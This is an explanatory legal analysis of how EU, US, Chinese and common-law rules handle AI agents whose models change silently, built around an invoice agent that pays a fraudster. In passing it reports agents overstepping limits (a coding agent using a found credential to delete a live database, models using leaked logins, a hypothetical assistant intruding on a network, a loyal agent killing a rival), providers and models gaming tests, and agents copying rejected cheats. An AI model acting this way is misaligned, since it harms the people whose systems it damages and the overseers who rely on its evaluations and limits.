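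The legal effect of the new tool depends on how the manufacturer uses it. If the finance director asks the agent to rate the clerks by how many mistakes they make, the agent is evaluating employees, which is a listed high-risk use. The manufacturer has then changed the agent's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't changed any code. But if the director asks only for fewer late payments, and the agent opens the personnel records and ranks the clerks without being asked, nobody has chosen a new purpose. Schnurr thinks Article 25 is badly suited to such cases because it assumes that a person decides what a system is for.

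Some legal duties still apply to an agent outside the high-risk category. If it phones or emails people, the Act's transparency rules may require its developer to ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that agents come under the EU's data protection and cybersecurity laws, and a tool that reads personnel records raises data protection questions.

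The European Commission has not yet resolved these questions. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the view that the existing definitions are enough to cover agents, and describes the Commission's regulatory thinking as "only preliminary at this stage". In May the Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and the Act also obliges it to issue guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). According to Uuk, the Act's advisory forum was still discussing agents as a possible topic for its work at a meeting in November.

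### Criticism of the Act's design

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act formally covers agents but fits them badly, because it regulates finished products, while an agent's risks also depend on the tools and permissions it receives later. If the manufacturer raised the agent's payment limit from £10,000 to £1 million, the agent would become far more dangerous, but its classification would not change.

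They also argue that the Act's division of responsibility does not solve the many-hands problem. A scaffold developer may get information from the model provider too late or in too little detail, and a deployer with a legal duty to oversee an agent may lack the technical means to monitor or override it. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a Microsoft-funded study comparing several areas of regulation, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view. They would keep the company that uses the AI primarily responsible but also bring its suppliers under the regulator's authority.

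The third criticism is that regulators rely largely on documents that companies write before release and on periodic reports afterwards, which can be out of date by the time anyone reads them. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to monitor agents' behaviour continuously, but doubt that the AI Office has the staff to do it. In late 2025 the office had 125 employees across six units, only two of which seem to deal with agents. METR, which mostly evaluates the risks of agents, has 30 employees. The AI Office pays its senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, while Britain's AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000.

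### The case for keeping it

In the *AI Act*, the European Commission defends its approach by arguing that most AI systems pose little or no risk, so the heaviest duties should apply only to uses that can seriously harm people. On this view, the light treatment of the invoice agent is deliberate. Its mistakes cost money that the manufacturer and its suppliers can usually recover, and a regulator that reviewed every new prompt in every accounts department would have no time to review the systems used in hiring or surgery.

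When systems are classified by intended purpose, a company also knows its duties before it starts work, rather than having to wait for test results as it would under a rule based on behaviour. If every change required a new assessment, providers would put off repairs, including urgent ones such as OpenAI's late-night fix for GPT-4o's sycophancy.

The Act is also less static than its critics suggest. High-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, whether or not anyone declares a modification. The code of practice requires companies to evaluate models as parts of agents, with tools. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes a meeting where the AI Office explained how companies can monitor models after release by analysing how people use them. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent security incidents. However, closer monitoring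 exposes more confidential data, such as the suppliers' emails and prices in an invoice agent's logs.

This defence works well for the invoice agent but less well for a general office agent, which can switch from paying invoices to ranking employees in an afternoon. The division of responsibility is the Act's weakest point, because neither a risk-based design nor a larger AI Office would ensure that the scaffold developer is told when its model changes.

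### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more exacting version of the planned change. Since a change in the law in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The agency's guidance on AI devices asks for three things:

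1. a description of each planned modification;
2. a protocol for carrying it out, including the data, the retraining, the tests and the results the new version must achieve;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together.

The manufacturer of an algorithm that looks for tumours in scans might have a plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would set the test images and the lowest acceptable accuracy in advance. If the retrained version fell below that accuracy, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan.

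The FDA's process avoids the loophole that the EU's rules leave for vague plans, because the FDA reviews the plan before it takes effect and expects specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan for the invoice agent would resemble the compatibility gate that Chishti and colleagues propose, with an outside authority approving the thresholds. The plan might allow a newer snapshot only if the agent asked a person about every changed bank account in 300 test cases.

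The method suits devices that do one measurable job. Replacing the model in a general agent can change thousands of behaviours, too many to list in a plan. A plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer controls. A device that used an outside model through an alias could change without anyone following the protocol, so its maker would need a fixed snapshot or its own copy of the weights. A plan for one device would not by itself prevent the problem at Schnurr's hospital, where the planned update worked but the neighbouring systems had not been prepared for it.

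### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a company must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize in it their assessments of catastrophic risk.

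The law does not define "substantial modification", but it requires the large companies to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Each company therefore sets its own threshold, though outsiders can read it and object. New weights could trigger a report, but a new system prompt or tool probably would not, because it leaves the model unchanged. The law places no duties on the manufacturer.

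Gardhouse and colleagues see California's law and New York's similar RAISE Act as an alternative to the EU's approach, because the laws' duties depend on who the developer is as well as on the product. They add that the laws could miss capable agents from smaller companies. This approach also solves only part of the problem they describe, since California's duty to report a change still depends on how much the model has been altered.

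New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. China already has a narrower rule on changes. Companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion must register them with the government and update the registration within ten working days if the details change. The details include the type of algorithm and its field of use, so an unannounced update that affected neither might go unreported. An agent that a company used only for its own invoices would normally be exempt.

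### Three triggers for disclosure

Under all these laws, somebody has to judge whether a change is "substantial". Abraham and Bucknall used a scorecard to assess providers and found that they rarely document changes to existing models. They propose replacing words like "substantial" with three triggers.

- The capability trigger applies if a model's score on a set of tests moves by more than a fixed amount, if it refuses requests much more or less often, or if it gains a dangerous ability. The provider must then carry out a full new evaluation.
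- The drift trigger applies if answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a threshold, or if the model keeps to a required format less often. The provider must update its documentation.
- The component trigger applies if the provider changes a part of the system around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing or the reasoning budget. The provider must record and disclose the change within a fixed period.

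Several changes from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of how the triggers might have worked.

| Change | Capability or drift trigger | Component trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic version of GPT-4o | Only if the prompts revealed sycophancy, which OpenAI's own release tests did not measure | No, because new weights are not on the list |
| Anthropic's change to how it spread requests across servers | Unlikely at first, since few requests went astray | Yes, if this counts as routing |
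| Lower reasoning budget in Claude Code | Possibly | Yes |
| Bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning | Only if the tests included sessions left idle for an hour | Doubtful, since Anthropic did not mean to change what the agent remembered |

The component trigger works best for changes to the surrounding system, and it needs no threshold. Its weakness is that it produces many entries, although a deployer could use software to search them for the parts its agent uses. The list should also include new weights, because otherwise a provider could retrain a model and disclose nothing as long as the scores stayed within bounds.

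The other two triggers depend on thresholds that nobody has set. Abraham and Bucknall call theirs illustrative and do not try to settle which behaviours matter or how much drift is too much. Providers know their models best but would benefit from lenient limits. The AI Office is more independent but short of experts, and Europe's standards bodies have already missed two deadlines for the high-risk rules. It might work for the AI Office to set limits for dangerous abilities and for deployers to set their own for ordinary work, since only the manufacturer knows how many badly formatted payments it can tolerate.

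Whoever sets the thresholds has to allow for chance. Suppose the limit is a change of five percentage points in the score on a 200-question test, and a model gets 80% right. If each version answers a fresh set of questions, chance alone will produce a gap that large between two versions' scores about one time in five. With 2,000 questions it will almost never do so, but the test will cost ten times as much.

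A provider could also stay under the limit by making changes in small steps. Five updates that each lower a score by two points would not trigger a five-point limit, although together they lower it by ten. Comparing each version with the last one the provider disclosed, instead of the one just before it, would prevent this.

Training to the test is harder to prevent. Providers who know the prompts can keep the answers to them steady while the model's other behaviour changes. They may do this without intending to deceive, because engineers work on the numbers that regulators check. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but accept that this would only reduce the problem. Even a secret test could fail if the model can detect that it is being tested. If tests are secret, a provider also cannot know before release whether an update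 will cross the threshold, so the law would have to count its deadline from the day the provider learns the result.

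## Who is liable for an act nobody foresaw

The AI Act regulates what companies do when a system changes. Whether they must compensate someone for a loss depends mostly on older areas of law, such as contract, negligence, product liability and agency.

Suppose the invoice agent has always asked a clerk when a supplier's bank details change. One night the model provider switches the alias to new weights without telling anyone. A week later a fraudster posing as the packaging supplier emails new bank details. The agent updates the record without asking and, over the next month, pays eight invoices of £900 each into the fraudster's account. Each payment is under the £1,000 threshold for a clerk's approval, so nobody notices until the real supplier asks for its £7,200, by which time the fraudster has disappeared.

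The supplier has the easiest claim. It delivered the packaging, and the manufacturer does not normally settle that debt by paying a stranger. The supplier does not have to prove that anyone was careless or explain how the agent works. The manufacturer therefore pays twice, and must then try to recover the money from the scaffold developer or the model provider.

The manufacturer's best chance of recovering its loss is a claim under its contract with the developer. If the developer promised 30 days' notice of any new model snapshot, the manufacturer has to prove only the promise, the breach and the resulting loss. The developer is usually liable for breaking a firm promise even if it didn't know about the update. But software contracts often cap what the developer must pay, for example at one year's fees, and the manufacturer may have no contract with the model provider at all.

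### Foreseeing the kind of harm

A negligence claim does not require a contract. In English law, the manufacturer would have to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and was careless, and that the carelessness caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Foreseeability matters because nobody can guard against a danger that a reasonable person could not have anticipated.

A defendant can be liable without having foreseen the exact event. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and exploded, badly burning a boy. The House of Lords allowed the claim because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, decided soon afterwards, a lid slipped into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted and burned a worker. The worker lost because, although a splash was foreseeable,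 the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

The outcome therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Any accounts department can foresee that a forged email might lead to a payment to a fraudster, but hardly anyone could foresee that an unannounced change of weights would stop this agent from asking about changed accounts. The broader description seems right here, because a rule in the scaffold that blocks payments to unconfirmed accounts would have prevented the loss whatever led the model to propose the payments.

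Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. This is a good objection when the kind of harm is new, but it gets weaker with each incident that becomes public. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that cyber incidents caused by agents will come to count as foreseeable risks. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

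The model provider can argue that it owed the manufacturer no duty of care, which is a better defence than unforeseeability. English courts rarely impose a duty of care for a purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant, and the provider has probably never heard of the manufacturer.

| Party | What it would probably owe | What the claimant must prove |
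|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (deployer) | £7,200 to the supplier | It delivered the goods and has not received the money |
| Scaffold developer | The manufacturer's loss, up to any cap in the contract | A broken promise, or that a careful developer would have blocked payments to unconfirmed accounts |
| Model provider | Probably nothing | A duty to protect a stranger from financial loss, a careless update, and that the update caused the payments |

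The manufacturer's own carelessness could reduce what it recovers in a negligence claim. A court might ask why the manufacturer let the agent edit bank details, or why it ran no daily tests.

### Proving that the update caused the payment

The old version might have made the same mistake. Suppose tests show that it failed to ask about 2% of changed accounts, and that the new version fails to ask about 20%. If the new version also fails wherever the old one would have, the chance that the update caused a particular failure is

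(20 − 2) / 20 = 90%.

Civil courts generally require a claimant to show that something is more likely than not, so 90% is enough. If the old version had failed 12% of the time, the figure would be (20 − 12) / 20 = 40%, and the claim could fail even though the update made the agent fail much more often.

Getting these figures requires running both versions on similar emails, which is impossible if the provider has withdrawn the old weights. The manufacturer can avoid needing them by blaming the missing rule in the scaffold instead of the update, since the rule would have blocked the payments under either version. The manufacturer therefore has a stronger claim against the developer, which may have known nothing about the update, than against the provider that made it.

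Negligence also leaves victims to bear their losses when everyone has been careful, because they must prove carelessness to recover damages. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

Product liability is strict, so the victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this to software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

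It will not help the manufacturer recover its £7,200. Only individuals, not companies, can claim for their own losses, and only for death or injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use professionally. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that financial loss alone is not covered. A private customer whose agent paid a fraudster could not use it to recover the money either.

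The directive does cover other damage that the same agent might do. Suppose a woman in Dublin buys the agent in 2027 to manage her household bills. If, after a silent update, it deletes her family photographs while clearing out old invoices, and she has no backup, she could claim for the loss under the directive.

1. She identifies the manufacturers. The scaffold developer made the agent, and the model is a component of it. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, the provider is liable too.
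2. She shows that the agent was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A warning that agents sometimes delete things is not enough to make it safe. In the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, the European Union adds that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product with the ability to "develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm.
3. The developer replies that the agent worked when she bought it. This would normally be a defence, but not if the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control. "Control" includes updates by a third party to which the manufacturer has consented. By building on an alias, the developer has probably consented to the provider's updates, even those it never hears about.
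4. She asks for evidence. Once her claim is plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant records, such as logs. If they don't, it must presume that the product was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, though the companies can then try to rebut the presumption.
5. If both companies are liable, she can recover the full amount from either. They cannot exclude her claim in their terms of service, and a fraudster's part in the damage would not reduce it.

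She can recover the cost of restoring the photographs. Whether she gets anything for their sentimental value depends on national law.

The companies can escape liability for an unforeseen defect by proving that nobody could have discovered it, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. Showing that their own engineers missed it is not enough. If running the new version on a few hundred ordinary tasks would have revealed the deletions, this defence should fail. It has a better chance if the fault appears only with a rare combination of files and instructions, as faults in agents often do. Courts will have to decide whether a defect counts as discoverable if finding it would have taken a million tests.

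The old rules initially cover an agent sold before 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later update can bring the agent under the new rules if the update amounts to a substantial modification. Changes from continuous learning can have the same effect.

### Whether the new rules will be ready

EU countries have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. By the summer, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted their laws and twelve countries had drafts, while others, including Ireland, had not published one (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2026). Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. In Germany, the new law applies to apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Five days before the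 deadline, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

Delay matters because a directive generally binds private companies only through national law. If Ireland has no new law when the agent deletes the photographs, the woman in Dublin may have to rely on the old rules, although Irish courts should read those in line with the directive as far as they can. National laws may also differ in substance. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that draft national laws differed on the state-of-knowledge defence, compensation for non-material damage and disclosure, which may lead claimants to seek the most favourable court. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* notes that Northern Ireland is the only part of the UK that has to implement the directive, by the same date.

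The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules and the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. The manufacturer would not get its money back under the AI Act, because the Act's main duties concern safety and disclosure.

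### Treating the AI like a human agent

Under agency law, a principal, such as an employer, that authorises an agent to act on its behalf and under its control is liable for much of what the agent does. If a clerk carelessly injures a visitor while doing her job, her employer normally has to pay damages even if it did nothing wrong.

Kolt combines this body of law with the economic theory of delegation to analyse AI agents. Three of the problems he identifies apply to the invoice agent.

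- **Information.** An agent usually knows more about its work than its principal does. The manufacturer sees a £900 payment, while the agent's input included the email that led to it. An employer could ask a clerk to explain, but a model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its decision.
- **Authority.** The manufacturer's instructions never settled whether the agent may accept new bank details from an email. The silent update changed how the agent filled that gap.
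- **Loyalty.** A human agent must put the principal's interests first. An AI agent may have no interests of its own, but its training and the emails it reads can still lead it to act against the manufacturer's interests.

Principals usually deal with such problems by rewarding good work, watching the agent and punishing misconduct. Kolt argues that these methods might fail with AI agents, which work at great speed and scale and make decisions that people cannot interpret. A clerk who might lose her job has a reason to phone the supplier, but the manufacturer cannot dock an AI agent's pay, and switching the agent off does not compensate anyone.

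Agency law also works best when it is clear whom an agent serves. An AI agent serves several parties (the provider, the scaffold developer and the manufacturer) whose wishes can conflict, as with Anthropic's hidden filter on Claude Fable 5. Reed and colleagues object that placing the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things it could neither know about nor control.

These objections show that the law cannot rely on deterring the AI, but they are weaker against using agency law to decide which people should pay. English courts have sometimes made two employers share liability for a borrowed worker, so having several principals does not rule out the analogy. An employer's liability also does not depend on whether the threat of dismissal would have deterred the employee. The analogy has a formal limit, however, because American law requires an agent to consent to the relationship,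 and software cannot consent.

The analogy is easiest to apply to contracts. Reed and colleagues describe a model law from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law body, that makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for its transactions unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. If the invoice agent ordered 5,000 boxes instead of 4,000, the manufacturer would probably have to pay for them. If it ordered four million, the supplier should have realised that something was wrong and checked with the manufacturer.

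### Risky agents without intentions

Some legal rules depend on what a person knew or intended, and a company might try to escape them by handing the work to software. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose two ways to prevent this. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They could also ignore intention and judge the people behind the program by an objective standard, usually reasonable care.

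Under this proposal, people could be liable for what an AI does on their behalf, for designing, training or supervising it badly, or for hosting it for others when they should know it may cause harm. Nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". If a careful clerk would have phoned the supplier before changing its bank details, the manufacturer would be held to the same standard when its AI agent makes the change.

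Ayres and Balkin argue that the law sometimes considers a person's state of mind to protect human liberty. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because a stricter rule might frighten people out of speaking. This reason does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened.

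That is convincing about intention, but most of the invoice dispute is about foreseeability, which an objective standard still requires. Comparing the agent with a human is also difficult if the agent makes fewer but different mistakes. Suppose clerks fall for three forged emails in a hundred and the agent falls for only one, but one that no clerk would have believed. A court that found the agent careless on that payment alone would discourage companies from using the safer method, but a court that looked only at its better overall record might excuse a mistake that one line of code would have prevented. A better test is whether the developer left out a simple safeguard, regardless of who would have made fewer mistakes overall.

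Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, go further towards treating an AI's conduct as intentional. They cite experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat such conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They would still attribute the conduct to people and would not make the AI a legal person.

### A defence that California has banned

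California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from claiming as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule would apply to all three companies in the invoice case if somebody sued them in California.

Defendants could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that they did not cause it, or that another company was more to blame. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would exclude evidence on these points, and the senate clarified the bill in September 2025. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which a defendant had succeeded with the banned defence. The law therefore changes little for now, though it stops companies from developing that defence as agents become more autonomous.

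Federal regulators may take a similar view. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa also describes an incident in April at PocketOS, a small software company. A coding agent had trouble with a login, found another credential in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. Calling the agent "rogue" does not explain why it could read a file containing such a powerful credential.

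### What courts have decided

In the best-known case, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could claim a reduced fare afterwards. The airline refused to pay, arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users can check the answers for themselves.

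Both rulings support holding a company responsible for what its AI tells people. But the companies' systems only supplied information, and neither ruling depended on whether anyone could have foreseen an agent's action.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, and the exchange cancelled them. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether one side had known of the mistake. Since the programs did only what their code specified, the majority looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the code, and ruled against the exchange. An AI agent has no such programmer, because nobody wrote down the steps it would take.

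PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (June 2026) described the question as still far from settled. A court that heard the invoice case would have to reason largely by analogy.

### Who pays and who can prevent it

Suppose the scaffold developer has 200 customers, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing £7,200 in this way. The expected loss is £14,400 a year (200 × 0.01 × £7,200). A rule that blocks payments to unconfirmed accounts would cost the developer £5,000 a year and prevent 90% of the losses.

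If the developer is liable only for negligence, and expects courts to find the failure unforeseeable, it saves £5,000 by leaving out the rule. If it is strictly liable, it pays £14,400 on average without the rule and £6,440 with it (£5,000 for the rule plus £1,440 in remaining liability). It therefore has a reason to add the rule, and also to look for precautions that no judge would have thought to require.

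| Arrangement | Who bears the unforeseen loss | Who has a reason to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The victim | Everyone, but only up to the care a court would expect |
| Strict liability for the deployer | The deployer | The deployer, which can limit payments but not fix the model |
| Strict liability for the developer or provider | That company, and its customers through higher prices | The company that can change the system |
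| Insurance | Everyone who pays premiums | The insurer, if it can check precautions and price them |

Strict liability has drawbacks too. Customers who expect full compensation may be less careful, so courts would still need to reduce awards when a customer's own mistakes contributed to the harm. A small developer may go bankrupt before it pays, in which case strict liability neither compensates the victim nor gives the developer much reason to spend more on safety.

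Insurance can provide the money, but silent updates make the risk unusually hard to insure. If the 200 customers suffer losses independently, the insurer can expect about two claims a year, and more than seven only about once in a thousand years. If a single faulty update causes losses for all of them at once, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1.44 million in the other. The insurer would have to hold much more capital and charge customers for it. It could require fixed snapshots, daily tests and payment limits before offering cover, as fire insurers require sprinklers.

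Banks are well placed to stop bad payments, but they are trying to avoid bearing the losses. JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses, according to ActuIA. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that the bank also blocks outside agents it detects logging in this way. The German bank Scalable Capital let AI assistants place trades, but required the customer's approval for each one and did not let the assistants withdraw money.

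US senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. For silent updates, a narrower rule might do more good. A provider could be strictly liable, up to a cap, for losses caused by a change it knew about and did not disclose. It could avoid most of that liability by publishing a notice, which costs very little and would give deployers a chance to run their tests. The rule would not cover accidental faults that the provider had not yet found. Claimants would still have to prove that the change caused the loss, so the provider would have to keep the old version available for comparison.

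## Whether agents should be regulated as a new kind of actor

If the invoice agent pays a fraudster, a person or company bears the loss, not the agent, under every liability rule that could apply. Some legal scholars expect this to work less well as agents become more capable and people supervise them less, so they want some legal rules to apply directly to agents. Their argument has three premises.

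1. Agents take consequential actions that no human chose or could have foreseen.
2. Rules addressed only to humans leave some of those actions ungoverned.
3. Rules addressed to agents would close the gap.

### Actions that nobody chose

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) includes a story set in 2030, in which a man accepts his AI assistant's offer to speed up his home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-weights agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI knocks on his door, because his house has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which AI approved the connection.

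The story is invented, but Gervais and Nay observed something similar on a small scale. They asked an agent to build a server with a login system, left it to choose the steps, and kept sabotaging its surroundings, for example by removing software it needed and corrupting its settings. In 50 trials the agent never swapped the goal for an easier one, and it hardly ever just repeated a failed command. In the harshest trials it sometimes switched to a different programming language, and it succeeded more often than in the mildest ones.

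A sceptic can answer that somebody chose to give the agent a task and a login. A manufacturer that lets an agent pay invoices has accepted that the agent will make payments nobody reviews, and any accounts department knows about forged emails. Desai and Riedl (2025) insist in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that agents are fundamentally software, despite the industry's rhetoric about digital workers.

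But an employer also chooses to hire a clerk, and nobody concludes that the employer chose the clerk's thefts. The first premise is true of most particular actions, but much less often of kinds of harm, which are usually what matter in negligence. The gap is therefore smaller than the premise suggests.

### Where rules for humans run out

Arbel and colleagues note that the person behind an agent may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, and that even a careful and solvent owner cannot check every decision without losing the benefit of having an agent. They compare holding only the owner liable to a legal system in which Walmart, but never the employee, could be liable for an employee's killing spree. Making Walmart pay might sometimes be right, but the employee knows his own plans and can prevent the crime simply by not committing it.

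Gervais and Nay prefer to compare AI agents with animals. A dog pursues its own goals, but the law regulates the owner rather than the dog. The owner of a dangerous dog must pay for the harm it causes, even if he was not careless. The same approach should work better for AI agents, because engineers design them and a court can examine the design.

A company that pays for every accident has a reason to use fewer agents or keep them away from dangerous work, even if it cannot make any single agent safer. Arbel and colleagues are therefore too quick to reply that making owners pay deters nothing if they had no practical way to prevent the harm.

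The second premise is more convincing where the humans escape liability altogether. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), are most concerned about governments, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. In one scenario, a president losing an election orders a team of military AI agents to kill her rival, and they steer his self-driving campaign bus off a bridge. A human officer might have refused the order, but an agent built only to be loyal would carry it out. Damages from the government would be a poor remedy even if a court could award them.

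### Whether agents would respond to rules

The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that liability cannot discipline a model directly, because the model has no property, reputation or freedom to lose. Gervais and Nay add that the developer or deployer ultimately bears the cost of any penalty.

Arbel and colleagues answer that a penalty can work on an agent that feels no fear. An agent that finds a program slow on old hardware will move the work elsewhere. By the same logic, a competent agent will obey the law if breaking it would use up money the agent needs for its task. They have built an online simulation in which language models adjust their behaviour to legal penalties.

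However, a simulation that states the penalty in advance is an easy test, whereas a real judgment may arrive two years after the agent finished its task. Vaid's experiments are also discouraging, since agents often copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected, though rejection is a mild penalty.

O'Keefe and colleagues avoid this difficulty by proposing that developers build agents that obey the law even when breaking it would be advantageous. This makes the third premise more plausible but changes its meaning, because the agent's duty becomes a design standard, and the developer is still responsible for meeting it.

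People who accept different parts of this argument have proposed five ways to treat agents.

### Software for which people answer

Desai and Riedl reject the third premise. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, such as an agent exceeding its authority. They then look for an engineering solution to each harm instead of trying to influence software with incentives and penalties.

Their main tool is the API. A bank's API accepts only a fixed set of requests from a program, so the bank can refuse a payment over the limit whatever the model proposes. They also rely on training models to refuse harmful requests. They found one important gap in that training, because computer science has no equivalent of a human agent's duty to avoid conflicts of interest, and they want developers to add one. They also want agents to explain their actions, so that a user can prevent or correct a mistake.

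This approach requires little new law, and existing law supports it. Kolt notes an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under common law. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that common-law agency requires the agent's consent.

The approach's weakness is that an API limits only the requests that go through it. In the security incidents of 2026, models used leaked logins and broke into systems nobody had given them access to.

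### Attribution without status

Gervais and Nay also want people to answer for agents, but they think it is a mistake to treat an agent's conduct as mere mechanical output. They separate an agent's status (whether it is a legal person) from attribution (whether a court should treat its conduct as intentional, and whose conduct it is). A court can settle attribution without considering status.

They propose that courts weigh five factors:

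- how much the agent decided for itself;
- whether it kept to its goal when it met obstacles;
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
- whether anybody can explain what it did;
- how risky the setting was.

Suppose the invoice agent tells the packaging supplier that the manufacturer will pay on Friday and would like another delivery, and the supplier sends one. A court could treat the message as a deliberate order and hold the manufacturer to it, even if the manufacturer proved that none of its staff had meant to order anything.

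Gervais and Nay argue that attribution differs from personhood because it works one area of law at a time. Treating the order as deliberate in contract law would not settle whether anybody had committed fraud, whereas personhood would bring a whole set of consequences at once. Attribution also gives the agent no rights and leaves the manufacturer to pay.

The proposal fits how courts already treat companies, which have no minds but can still commit crimes that require intent. Its drawback is that nobody has assigned weights to the five factors, and a company could not easily predict how a judge would apply them to an agent that had done something new.

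### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues propose treating an AI agent as a "legal actor", which means the law would recognise it as capable of acting and impose duties on it without having to grant it any rights. The law already separates rights from duties, since young children have rights but few duties. They respond to the objection that an agent is only a tool with the example of a knife. If a knife could perceive that somebody was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, they argue, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

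Suppose the finance director tells the invoice agent to pay £50,000 to her brother's firm and record it as packaging. O'Keefe and colleagues describe abilities that suggest a procedure for checking such an instruction, though they do not set one out.

1. The agent finds the laws that might apply, searching statutes and court decisions if necessary. Here they include the laws on fraud and false accounting.
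2. It applies them to the facts. The records contain no order from the brother's firm and no delivery.
3. It estimates how likely the payment is to be illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues would let an agent run some legal risk, because one that refused whenever it had a doubt would be useless.
4. It pays if the risk is acceptable and refuses if it is not, whatever the director wants. In a hard case it consults a human lawyer.

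O'Keefe and colleagues contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when doing so serves its user. A henchman would consider how likely the auditors were to notice the £50,000. They expect demand for henchmen, because every legal limit on an agent makes it a little less useful to its owner.

They would start by requiring agents to obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules on injuring others, not every law. In government and perhaps other high-stakes work, a deployer would have to show that an agent follows the law before using it. They are unsure whether ordinary businesses should face the same requirement, so it might not apply to the invoice agent. They also leave open how a court should handle offences, such as fraud, that depend on a state of mind.

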